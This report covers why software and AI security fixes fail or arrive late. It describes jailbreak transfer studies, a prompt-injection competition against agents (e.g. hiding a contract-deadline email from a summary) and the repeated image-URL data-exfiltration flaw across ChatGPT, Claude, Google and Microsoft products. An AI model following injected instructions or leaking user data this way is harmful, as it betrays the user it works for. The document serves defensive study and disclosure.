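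These percentages are the share of zero-days caused by faulty patches, not the chance that a patch will fail. Suppose two companies each suffer ten zero-days in a year, four of them caused by faulty patches, so both have a share of 40%. If the first company issued 100 patches and the second 1,000, attackers exploited failures in 4% of the first company's patches and 0.4% of the second's. Google's figures cover only the flaws that attackers chose to exploit and defenders noticed, and attackers have good reason to choose variants, which take less work. The figures leave out both the patches that worked and the faulty ones that nobody exploited.

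### Testing the patches themselves

*X.js* (2026), a collection of flaws in packages for the JavaScript system Node.js, tested whether patches worked by running an attack on the version of each package that the public advisory listed as repaired. For 94 advisories, the attack still worked. Some of these advisories may simply have named the wrong version, so the researchers tried the same attacks on the latest releases. Two packages were still vulnerable, one with more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other with more than 500,000.

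*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel, the earliest from 2005. Eleven left part of the original flaw in place, while 15 repaired it wrongly or introduced a new one. Public descriptions often confuse the two kinds of failure, so a search for fixes labelled "incomplete" won't produce a reliable count.

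Automated tools have trouble recognising incomplete patches. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) found that models trained to detect vulnerable code caught fewer flaws whose first patch had been incomplete than flaws that needed only one patch. The models often classified the original, partly repaired and fully repaired code the same way, because the versions differed by only a few lines.

Another approach is to attack each repair as soon as it is written. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) did this for 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One AI agent received a description of a flaw and built a working attack. A second agent changed the program until that attack failed. The first agent then looked for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the repaired program. If it succeeded, the second agent wrote a new repair, and the process continued for up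 to four rounds. A separate program ran every attack and recorded the result, so neither agent judged its own success.

In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacking agent got round a repair that had blocked the original attack, and it found 68 such bypasses in total. The success rate did not fall overall in later rounds. It was 41% in the first round, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth, though only eight runs reached the fourth. In those eight runs, every earlier repair had failed, so they probably involved the flaws that were hardest to fix.

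The 41% rate is for repairs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and human programmers might do better or worse. It is also an upper limit on the rate of different bypasses, because the system rejected exact repeats but did not check whether a new attack was the old one in another encoding. But the same small model was also the attacker, and a stronger one could have found bypasses in some of the 60 runs that had none.

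The researchers also tested the official fixes from the projects' maintainers. For 40 of the 101 flaws, they demonstrated at least one attack that worked both before and after the fix. They treat these as candidate gaps, since nobody had confirmed that every one was a security problem. But maintainers later closed 14 of the gaps themselves, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. Unlike Google's figures, the 40% is a share of the patches tested, but it is not a general failure rate because the 101 flaws are not a random sample.

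One of these gaps was in plexus-utils, a library that helps to build Java programs. The library unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could place files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's destination path began with that folder's name, but this also allowed files into a neighbouring folder whose longer name began the same way. They corrected the check in 2025. Programmers on other projects in the collection had made the same mistake in their own official fixes, which the plexus-utils correction did not change.

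Repeated attacks improved the repairs. The researchers tested the repairs on a separate set of attacks that the official fixes stopped and neither agent had seen. On average, repairs written in a single pass blocked 78.1% of these attacks, while repairs that went through the full process blocked 84.7%. The full process raised the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09, which is cheap for a security fix, but its repairs still missed about 15% of the attacks.

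### Fixes that later changes undo

The Safari regression in Google's count followed a thorough fix. In 2013 the researcher Sergei Glazunov reported a flaw in WebKit, the engine that displays web pages in Safari. WebKit keeps a record of the pages a user has visited, and it could delete an entry while another part of the program was still reading it. In a separate article, Stone (2022) found that the developers had closed every route to the flaw, including routes Glazunov had not reported. They also added a test and further protections, and explained the change in detail.

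In December 2016 a programmer reorganised some of this code, adding 1,336 lines and deleting 1,325 across 95 files. One of the edits removed the protection from a route that the 2013 fix had closed. An edit two months earlier, apparently unrelated tidying, had probably made that protection look unnecessary. Stone doubted that any reviewer could have followed the security consequences of every line in changes of this size. The flaw remained in Safari for five years, until Apple fixed it again in January 2022. By then attackers were exploiting it, though Stone could not establish for how long.

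The 2013 test should have given a warning, but it found nothing when Stone ran it on the vulnerable version. It followed the route in Glazunov's report, but the 2016 edit had reopened a different one. The extra protections from 2013 also blocked the method the test used. A separate test for each route might have caught the change, although someone would first have had to work out how to trigger the flaw through each of them.

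A study of Android apps suggests that some kinds of fix disappear far more often. In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 100 apps that had failed to check a server's certificate, the digital document that proves an app has reached the right server. Without this check, someone who controls the network can read or alter the app's traffic. The researchers tested one version of each app per quarter over five years, 1,720 versions in all. Developers ever fixed the flaw in only 13% of the apps, and it returned after a fix "in 39% of cases".

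The 39% and 13% figures are hard to reconcile. The more likely reading seems to be that the flaw returned at least once in 39 of the 100 apps, and that the 13% are the apps that got rid of it for good. The other reading is that the 39% refers to the 13 apps that had fixed the flaw, so about five of them lost the fix. But Yang and colleagues also report an average of 0.61 returns per app, which makes 61 returns across 100 apps, and no app had more than four, so 13 apps could have had at most 52.

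The researchers' methods may also have inflated the number of returns. They selected apps in which they had confirmed the flaw, so they probably missed apps whose developers had fixed it permanently before the study. Their tool runs each app automatically and monitors its connections. If it failed to trigger the faulty connection in one version but triggered it in the next, the flaw would seem to have been fixed and then returned. Some returns could also be the same kind of mistake from a new source rather than a failed fix, since 41% of the flaws the researchers traced came from other companies' libraries. The study is therefore good evidence that apps often become vulnerable again, but weaker evidence that 39% of fixes fail.

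### Fixes that arrive late

A flaw can also survive in one company's product long after another company has fixed it. Many Android phones have a Mali graphics chip, designed by the company Arm. Arm also writes the driver, the software that controls the chip. Phone makers include the driver in their own versions of Android, so when Arm fixes a flaw in the driver, each phone maker has to add the new version and send it to users.

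In June 2022 Jann Horn, another Project Zero researcher, began examining the Mali driver after seeing Stone present a flaw in it that attackers had used. Within three weeks he had found five more exploitable flaws. Arm fixed them in July and August, and Project Zero published the details about a month later. The team then tested its own phones. Beer, also of Project Zero, reported that November that every one with a Mali chip was still vulnerable and that no phone maker's security bulletin mentioned Arm's fix. The affected phones included Google's own Pixels, even though a Google team had found the flaws. Beer had also heard from several sources that sellers of secret exploits already had some of the flaws, which would make this a case of rediscovery too.

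Fixes for two other Mali flaws took even longer to reach Android's security bulletin. Arm fixed one in October 2022, and Google found attackers using it in November, but the fix did not appear in the bulletin until April 2023. Arm patched the other in January 2022, when attackers were already known to be exploiting it. Attackers used it again in December against users of Samsung's browser, and it entered the bulletin in June 2023, 17 months after Arm's patch. For the owner of an unpatched phone, a flaw like this is as dangerous as a zero-day, and it takes the attacker less work because the patch is public. Stone and colleagues saw fewer such cases on Android in 2023, but described the problem as continuing.

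Fixes to Android's kernel go through more steps. Linux developers repair the original code, and Google adds the repair to its own Android version, from which it makes monthly release branches. A phone maker builds its software from one of these branches. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tracked the fixes for 17 flaws through these steps, counting each flaw separately for every branch or phone model it affected. The delays in this table start from the date of the Linux fix.

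| Destination | Cases fixed | Median delay | Cases not fixed | Median time without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly Android kernel branches | 201 | 21.5 days | 196 | At least 146.8 days |
| Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 releases | 8 | 181 days | 9 | At least 154 days |

The Pixel median comes from only eight cases, but the fix took more than 60 days to arrive in all of them. Both medians also understate the typical wait because they exclude flaws that were still unfixed. When Shehada and Qian included the unfixed cases on the monthly branches, the median rose from 21.5 days to at least 71.4 days.

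Regular updates did not prevent these delays. A phone usually stays on one dated branch, which receives only some later fixes. For one flaw, a repaired branch was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still using an older branch on 15 September, after three software releases, two of which had updated the kernel. In four of the eight fixed cases, the phone got the repair only because Google moved it to a different branch.

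Like a phone maker, a company that runs its own copy of an AI model has to notice, test and install the developer's new version. If the company uses the model on the developer's servers, the developer can make the fix centrally, but only for customers using the repaired version.

Shehada and Qian suggest that phone makers may not always realise which kernel changes are urgent. Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in Android's security bulletin when the paper was written. Of the eight Pixel cases that had been fixed, three involved widely publicised flaws. Those fixes reached the phones a median of 96 days after becoming available for the relevant line of the kernel, compared with 161 days for the other five. Publicity may have helped, but other publicised flaws were still unfixed on the same phones.

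## Does an attack on one AI model work on others?

The flaws in Arm's driver affected many phones because the phones ran the same code. Companies that train their own AI models don't share code in this way, so nobody can tell from the design of two chatbots whether a jailbreak on one will work on the other, and someone has to test it. Researchers have trained nearly identical models and compared their weak points. They have also tested attacks that worked on one company's model on other companies' models.

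### Training the same model again

Developers build a chatbot's model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model. In post-training, the developer teaches the base model to answer questions and to refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve randomness. In pretraining, a number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the random order in which it goes through the documents.

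Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce a model with the same weak points. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of small base models that covers 25 data recipes, each a choice of documents and of how to filter and mix them. For each recipe, DataDecide has three one-billion-weight base models that differ only in their pretraining seed. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the post-training seed, which sets the order of the examples, and so produced 150 models.

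Each model answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated classifier labelled every answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model that refused a prompt in 5 of its 20 answers had a non-refusal rate of 75% on that prompt. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across all the prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' rates rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The researchers also corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt, which would otherwise keep the correlation below 1 even for two identical models.

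| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The run mattered more than the data in all 25 recipes, although Chang and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that the data would matter at least as much as the seed. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one list that the other accounts for, which is 97% for two copies of one base model and 66% for two separate runs on the same data.

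Reusing the seed barely raised the correlation between models. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and the order of documents the same. Models built from the original run and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the figure for copies. Graphics processors don't always carry out a calculation in exactly the same order, and in a short test, repeated runs like these already had slightly different weights after the first training step. A company that retrained a model from the same files with the same settings would probably still end up with different weak points.

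The classifier missed many refusals, so its non-refusal rates are too high. An audit lowered the average from 53% to 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, copies of one base model still agreed more closely than separate runs did.

### The best attack changes, but strong attacks stay strong

In 1,212 of the prompts, one of 91 attack templates surrounds one of 300 harmful requests, so Chang and colleagues could rank the templates on each model. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another copy of the same base model in 67% of pairs. When the second model came from a separate run on the same data, the figure was only 27%. (A template picked at random would match about 1% of the time.)

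In contrast to this result, another measurement in the same paper suggests that the prompts that work best against one model also work well against another. For each model, the researchers took the 322 prompts that broke it most often, a tenth of the total, and tried them on a second model. Compared with their success rate on the first model, the prompts succeeded 99.4% as often on another copy of the same base model, 93.1% as often on a model from a separate run, and 91.9% as often on a model from a separate run with different data.

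An invented example with five templates shows how both results can be true.

| Template | Success rate on model 1 | Success rate on model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 84% |
| B | 90% | 85% |
| C | 88% | 82% |
| D | 40% | 55% |
| E | 10% | 20% |

The three strongest attack templates succeed 90% of the time on model 1 and about 84% of the time on model 2. The best template changes from A on model 1 to B on model 2 because several strong templates are nearly level, so a small shift in their success rates changes which one is best.

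In the real data, even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from a separate run 25% of the time, compared with 2% on a copy of the same base model. Prompts rarely went from succeeding at least 90% of the time on one model to at most 10% on a model from a separate run. This happened in only 0.2% of comparisons, or about seven of the 3,211 prompts used for this count.

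The 93% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the prompts were fairly successful in general. By the classifier's count, an average prompt broke an average model 53% of the time, so even prompts chosen at random would have scored at least 53% on this measure. On a stricter test, prompts that succeeded at least nine times in ten on one model reached the same level on a separate run 61% of the time. Even on a copy of the same base model, the rate was only 75%, partly because 20 answers give a rough estimate. Only 0.5% of the prompts reached that level on a model from each of the 75 base models.

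A company that wants to learn from another's fixes therefore benefits much more from the whole list of strong attacks than from the single best one. If Alder blocks only the template that works best on its own model and tells Birch about it, Birch's worst problem is probably a different template. If Alder sends all the templates that often succeed, Birch can expect most of them to work on its model too, and can train and test against them. Some may still fail on Birch's model, and templates that Alder didn't send may work. Chang and colleagues similarly conclude that a single company may need to repeat its attack testing after a new pretraining run, even if the data haven't changed.

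The researchers also found a small benefit from differences between models. If a system refuses whenever either of two models refuses, fewer jailbreaks get through reliably. Pairing models from separate training runs reduced the share of reliable jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as pairing two copies of one base model, with almost no difference in needless refusals. The researchers had predicted a factor of 1.5.

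### Changing the safety data

All the models so far had learned to refuse from the same examples, whereas two rival companies would normally use different ones. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of post-training with the same number from other public sources, mainly for the three base models of one data recipe.

| What the two models have in common | Same safety examples | Different safety examples |
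|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.985 | 0.558 |
| The same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.814 | 0.470 |

Changing the safety examples had a larger effect than changing the pretraining run. The researchers had predicted that a base model's weak points would mostly stay the same when the safety examples changed, with a correlation above 0.811. The correlation was only 0.558, so they limited their main claim to models with the same post-training. Their finding that the pretraining run matters far more than the data therefore applies only to pretraining data.

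The disagreement was concentrated in one group of prompts. On the 1,212 prompts that used the 91 handwritten templates, two versions of one base model trained on different safety examples still correlated at 0.821. On the other 2,000, from the WildJailbreak dataset, the correlation was 0.390. The original safety examples included almost 50,000 from WildJailbreak's training set, and the replacements included none. Training on one style of attack therefore probably changes how a model responds to that style more than how it responds to others. If so, sharing examples of a new attack could change how another company's model responds to that attack, but might not protect it against attacks written differently.

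For models from two companies, 0.470 is probably a better guide than 0.779, though it comes from one data recipe and very small models. Even those pairs had the same architecture, the same size and most of the same post-training. Chang and colleagues also compared all 150 of their original models with one that the research institute Ai2 had built separately, using similar post-training, and found an average correlation of 0.636.

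### Models that process text alike

Two models may share weak points because they process text in similar ways. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and two models can organise these alike even if their weights have nothing in common. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measured this similarity for 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. They counted two models as similar if these closest prompts were often the same for both. Because the prompts were harmless, the measure depended little on how the models refuse.

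They then applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten answers to each attack from every model. For every pair of models, they checked how well an attack's strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. None of the most similar pairs had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similar representations seem to be sufficient but not necessary for attacks to transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

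Their measure reflects how the attacks rank by strength, not how many succeed. A pair of models can score highly even if model 2 resists nearly every attack, as long as the few that beat it are also the strongest on model 1. Many of the models were also related, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in the same sizes. Related models may have both similar representations and similar weak points because one developer built them in much the same way.

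Chang and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing a model's internal values. They measured how strongly each prompt activated a pattern that their models use in refusing. Then, for each prompt, they set this single value in one model to match that of a model from a separate run. Two copies of a model agree more often than two models from separate runs, and this change closed about half of that gap. It worked in all 12 tests, though these covered only one data recipe. Separate runs apparently differ in large part because the same prompt activates the refusal pattern more strongly in one model than in another.

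Fine-tuning a model leaves many of its representations in place, which may make the fine-tuned model's weak points predictable. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested this on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B. It predicted which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned model it had not used for training, using only the original model's representations, and was right about 75% of the time. A deployer that fine-tunes a public model should therefore expect to inherit many of its jailbreaks, including ones that people find later.

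Attacks transfer less reliably between less closely related models. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared jailbreak methods across several models and found that the most transferable one succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

### A public competition in prompt injection

Prompt injection provides better evidence about commercial models, because contestants have attacked many of them under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with several developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Contestants attacked AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as an email program or a web browser. They wrote text for one place that the agent would read,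 such as an email or a code comment. In most of the 41 scenarios, the text had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In one of these, the user asks for any urgent emails, and the attack has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include the failed attempts contestants made while working out an attack, so they mostly measure how hard people found each model to beat. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters around their models, so a finished product might block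 some of the attacks that succeeded here.

To measure transfer, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The results also depended heavily on which model an attack had first worked on.

| Model that the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
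|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (same model) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* takes this to mean that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. That is a little overstated, since more than half of the Opus attacks failed on some models. But attacks also often failed on their original targets when the organisers repeated them. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat succeeded at least half the time. If an attack works only about half the time on its original target, a 44% success rate on another model is only slightly lower.

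The top row is also based on only 44 attacks. In the main part of the competition, contestants beat Opus 4.5 in just 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 44 attacks therefore probably come from a narrow set of scenarios. If those scenarios were the easiest for attackers, the attacks would work well on every model for that reason alone.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that contestants may have inflated the transfer rates by adapting attacks that had worked on one model for use on another. Someone might find an attack on Qwen, then reword it until it also worked on Opus. The attack would be recorded as a success against Opus, and its later success on Qwen would look like transfer from the stronger model to the weaker one, even though the attack was first found on Qwen.

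The competition's most striking example of attacks working across models came from one contestant. When the researchers grouped successful attacks with almost the same wording, the largest group contained 63, all by this contestant. These attacks presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, and together they succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. This shows that a determined person with one template and small changes of wording could beat models from several companies. It doesn't show that different attackers independently found the same weakness, or that one exact text works on nine models.

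Many attacks didn't work on other models. The organisers published 95 that worked on Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). A company that receives a report about another company's model can't assume that its own model has the same flaw, particularly if the other model is easier to attack.

### Why attacks on strong models seem to transfer better

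A smaller experiment helps explain the pattern in the table, because every model faced the same attacks. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as checking a calendar, on copies of six popular websites from REAL, an existing test environment. They paired each task with each of 35 planted messages, for a total of 630 tests. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

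On average, 82.5% of the attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on the other five models. For attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the average was 39.1%. Korgul and colleagues conclude that how well attacks transfer depends on how robust the first model is, and that an attacker could develop attacks on the strongest model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

Most of this difference comes from how many tests each model failed. GPT-5 failed 80 of the 630 tests and DeepSeek-R1 failed 273, with 71 failures in common. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if every attack that beat GPT-5 had also beaten DeepSeek-R1, the second figure would have been only 29% (80 of 273). Attacks that beat a model with many failures will always transfer at a low rate to a model with few.

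The same pattern holds for all six models. The table's averages for the middle four, and its failure counts for three of them, are calculated from the percentages that Korgul and colleagues published.

| Model | Tests failed, out of 630 | Average share of these that other models also failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% |
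| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% |

Attacks on models that failed fewer tests transferred to other models at higher rates. Llama 4 Maverick fit this pattern, with the second-highest transfer rate, even though it wasn't a strong model here. With no attack present, it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 89% for GPT-5, so it may have avoided some attacks by getting stuck.

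GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless failed more of the same tests than chance would predict. They had 71 failures in common, compared with about 35 expected if each had failed the same number of tests at random (80 × 273 ÷ 630). The design of the tests explains some of the difference. Buttons fooled the agents far more often than links did, and they account for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. If half the tests used buttons, which is roughly what the design implies, this alone would raise the expected overlap to about 47. The remaining 24 or so shared failures must have another cause, such as messages that persuade both models.

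The competition's published transfer rates can't distinguish between two explanations. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, while attacks on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks. The other possibility is that attacks differ only in strength and models only in resistance, in which case an attack strong enough to beat Opus would usually beat less resistant models too.

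A company deciding which attack reports to share should start with the attacks that work on the most resistant models, because other companies are likely to need a fix for those. There are more attacks on the weakest models, but many of them don't matter to other companies.

### Shared ancestry, shared data or a shared weakness

Shared ancestry has the best support of the proposed explanations, at least among related models. Two copies of one base model with the same safety training had almost identical weak points, and the weak points of Llama-2's descendants were predictable. The effect may extend to models that one developer releases in succession. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition with 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security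 test*, a single attack from that competition succeeded 58%, 50% and 45% of the time on three of Google's Gemini models. But shared ancestry can't explain why attacks on a Claude model also work on Grok or Qwen, if their developers pretrained them separately.

Similar training data could explain why an attack on one model works on another. The idea comes from research on image recognition. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust" features, which are patterns that help a model give the right answer but that a small change to the input can disrupt. If two companies train on many of the same web pages, their models may depend on the same fragile patterns.

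Chang and colleagues' main result seems to count against this, since models with different data recipes agreed almost as well as models with the same one. But all 25 recipes draw heavily on web pages, and this overlap could partly explain why the correlation between different recipes was as high as 0.779. A proper test would need models whose training data hardly overlap. The evidence is clearer for safety data, where changing the examples had a large effect. If two companies use similar examples to train their models to refuse, the models may well have similar gaps.

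The last explanation is that all these models share a basic weakness in how they follow instructions. An agent receives both its user's request and the contents of an email as text, and it has to work out which instructions to obey. Developers train models to follow instructions well, so an instruction hidden in an email can work on any of them. Dziemian and colleagues favour this explanation for the simulation template because the template worked on models from several families. They also found that attacks imitating a model's own reasoning were among the most successful against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's and those with public weights alike.

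A common weakness would explain why contestants beat all 13 models, but not why some were much harder to beat. The same set of attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. General ability doesn't explain this difference either. Attacks succeeded only slightly less often on models that scored higher on a difficult science test, and the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that how a developer trains its models matters more.

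Each of these explanations calls for a different fix. If the models were built from the same original model, its developer can repair the original, but deployers still have to adopt the new version. If the cause is similar safety data, companies can exchange the examples they are missing. A general weakness in following instructions is harder to fix because each developer has to reduce it in its own models. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL suggests that developers can reduce it a great deal.

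## What happened when one data leak was fixed product by product?

Attackers often use prompt injection to steal private data, which they must then get out of the product. Since 2023, researchers have found the same way to do this in one AI product after another. The product displays an image from an outside website, and the request for the image carries the data to whoever runs that site. The flaw is in the ordinary code that displays a model's answers, not in the model's weights, so a fix should be about as easy to copy as a software patch.

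### How an image request leaks data

Chatbots format their answers with simple marks, such as asterisks around a word to make it bold. Another mark inserts an image from a web address. When the answer appears on screen, the user's browser immediately contacts that address to fetch the image. The address can also contain other text, just as a search page's address contains the search terms, and the computer that receives the request can record all of it.

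Suppose a user asks Alder's email assistant to summarise the week's messages. One message, sent by an attacker, contains hidden instructions that make the model add an image to its summary. The image's address leads to the attacker's website and ends with a few words from the user's other emails. When the browser requests the image, the website records the address, and the attacker can read those words in it. The user doesn't have to click on anything, and the image can be a single transparent dot.

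The leak requires private data, text from an untrusted source and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running collection of such cases. He argues that the way to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

The standard fix is for a company to list the sites its pages may load images from, using a browser feature called Content Security Policy. The browser then won't fetch images from any other site, even if an injection has taken over the model. A company can also stop displaying images, or ask the user before loading each one.

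### The first fixes

Roman Samoilenko noticed the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found it independently a few days later. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) summarised Samoilenko's version, in which an attacker had to trick the user into pasting text into the chat. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* showed that attackers didn't need this trick when ChatGPT used plugins, add-ons that let it read web pages and other outside material.

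Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft, which ran Bing Chat, on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April. After some discussion, OpenAI told him that the behaviour was a feature and that it planned no changes. Microsoft accepted the report and told him on 15 June that it had fixed the flaw. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* that his earlier attacks no longer worked and that the page now loaded images from only four Bing addresses.

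Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude in 14 days. Its fix, described in Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, was to make users click a button before an image loads. Microsoft still had the flaw in the Azure AI Playground, a website where developers try out models, when Rehberger reported it in late July, more than five weeks after the Bing Chat fix. Microsoft fixed it there by inserting a space that breaks the image markup, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. Google's security team accepted a report about Generative AI Studio, a similar tool for developers, in 22 minutes. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that Google then stopped displaying images and links in that tool.

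By October 2023, three of OpenAI's competitors had fixed the flaw in at least one product, each in its own way, while ChatGPT still had it. In December, OpenAI made the web version of ChatGPT check with an OpenAI server whether an address was safe before displaying an image from it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tested 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. An attacker could therefore still leak small amounts of text, one character at a time.

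### New products with the old flaw

OpenAI had put its check in ChatGPT's web page, so every other ChatGPT app needed its own version. Rehberger pointed this out in December 2023, when the iPhone app lacked the check. In 2024 OpenAI released macOS and Android apps that also lacked it. By then ChatGPT could remember facts between conversations, and an injection could store an instruction there that leaked everything the user typed from then on. Rehberger demonstrated the full attack to OpenAI in June 2024. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September, 17 months after his first report, as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* recounts. The fix stopped the leak, but web pages could still plant false memories.

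Three more Google products had the same leak after those of 2023. The first was the assistant in Colab, a service for writing and running code. In November 2023 Rehberger read the hidden instructions that Google had given this assistant, which told the model not to display images. Somebody on the Colab team had apparently heard of the problem, but the fix seems not to have reached the team. An injection can override instructions to a model, and Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) shows one doing so.

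Google confirmed the flaw in NotebookLM, a tool for analysing documents, but had not fixed it 132 days after the report. After Rehberger published the details in Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, the NotebookLM team contacted him, and a fix was in place within about five days. In August 2024 he got an image leak to work in Google AI Studio, where he had reported one before. He couldn't tell whether an earlier fix had failed or the gap had always been there. Google's security desk gave no date for a fix, so he wrote publicly to a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, and Google fixed the leak within 24 hours, according to Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*. These are only two cases, but in both the fix came soon after he went public.

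GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had the flaw in Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. Rehberger reported it in February 2024, and GitHub replied that it was already tracking the problem. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Rehberger thought GitHub had fixed it by no longer displaying images, but Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* said GitHub had blocked only images from untrusted sites. A GitHub summary of a Copilot fix, republished as Vulners' *GitHub*, also mentions a list of trusted domains. Willison was probably right, because in 2025 another researcher got data out through images that GitHub still allowed.

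Anthropic had to fix the leak a second time in late 2024, in Claude's iPhone app. In 2025, researchers found it in products from two more companies, GitLab and Sourcegraph. GitLab's assistant, Duo, could leak private code. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* that a demonstration he had built long before for other purposes also worked on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding assistant. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw quickly, but Microsoft's standard fix had already been public for two years.

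The flaw reached Google's Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI, through code from an existing product, Windsurf. Google had paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to that code. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. When Google released Antigravity that November, he repeated his tests and found the same flaws, including the image leak. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* doesn't establish whether Google knew about those reports when it bought the licence.

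In Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that handles office tasks, the image that leaks the data appears in a different program. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts a message in Teams, but the security company PromptArmor found that it doesn't ask when the recipient is the user. An injection could therefore make Cowork send the user a message containing an image. The leak happened when the user opened the message in Teams or Outlook, so a safe display inside Cowork would not have prevented it. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the attack worked in all five trials and leaked links from which anyone could download the user's files.

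### Getting past the approved list

An approved-sites list works only if attackers can't receive data through any site on it. Researchers have published at least eight cases in which attackers could.

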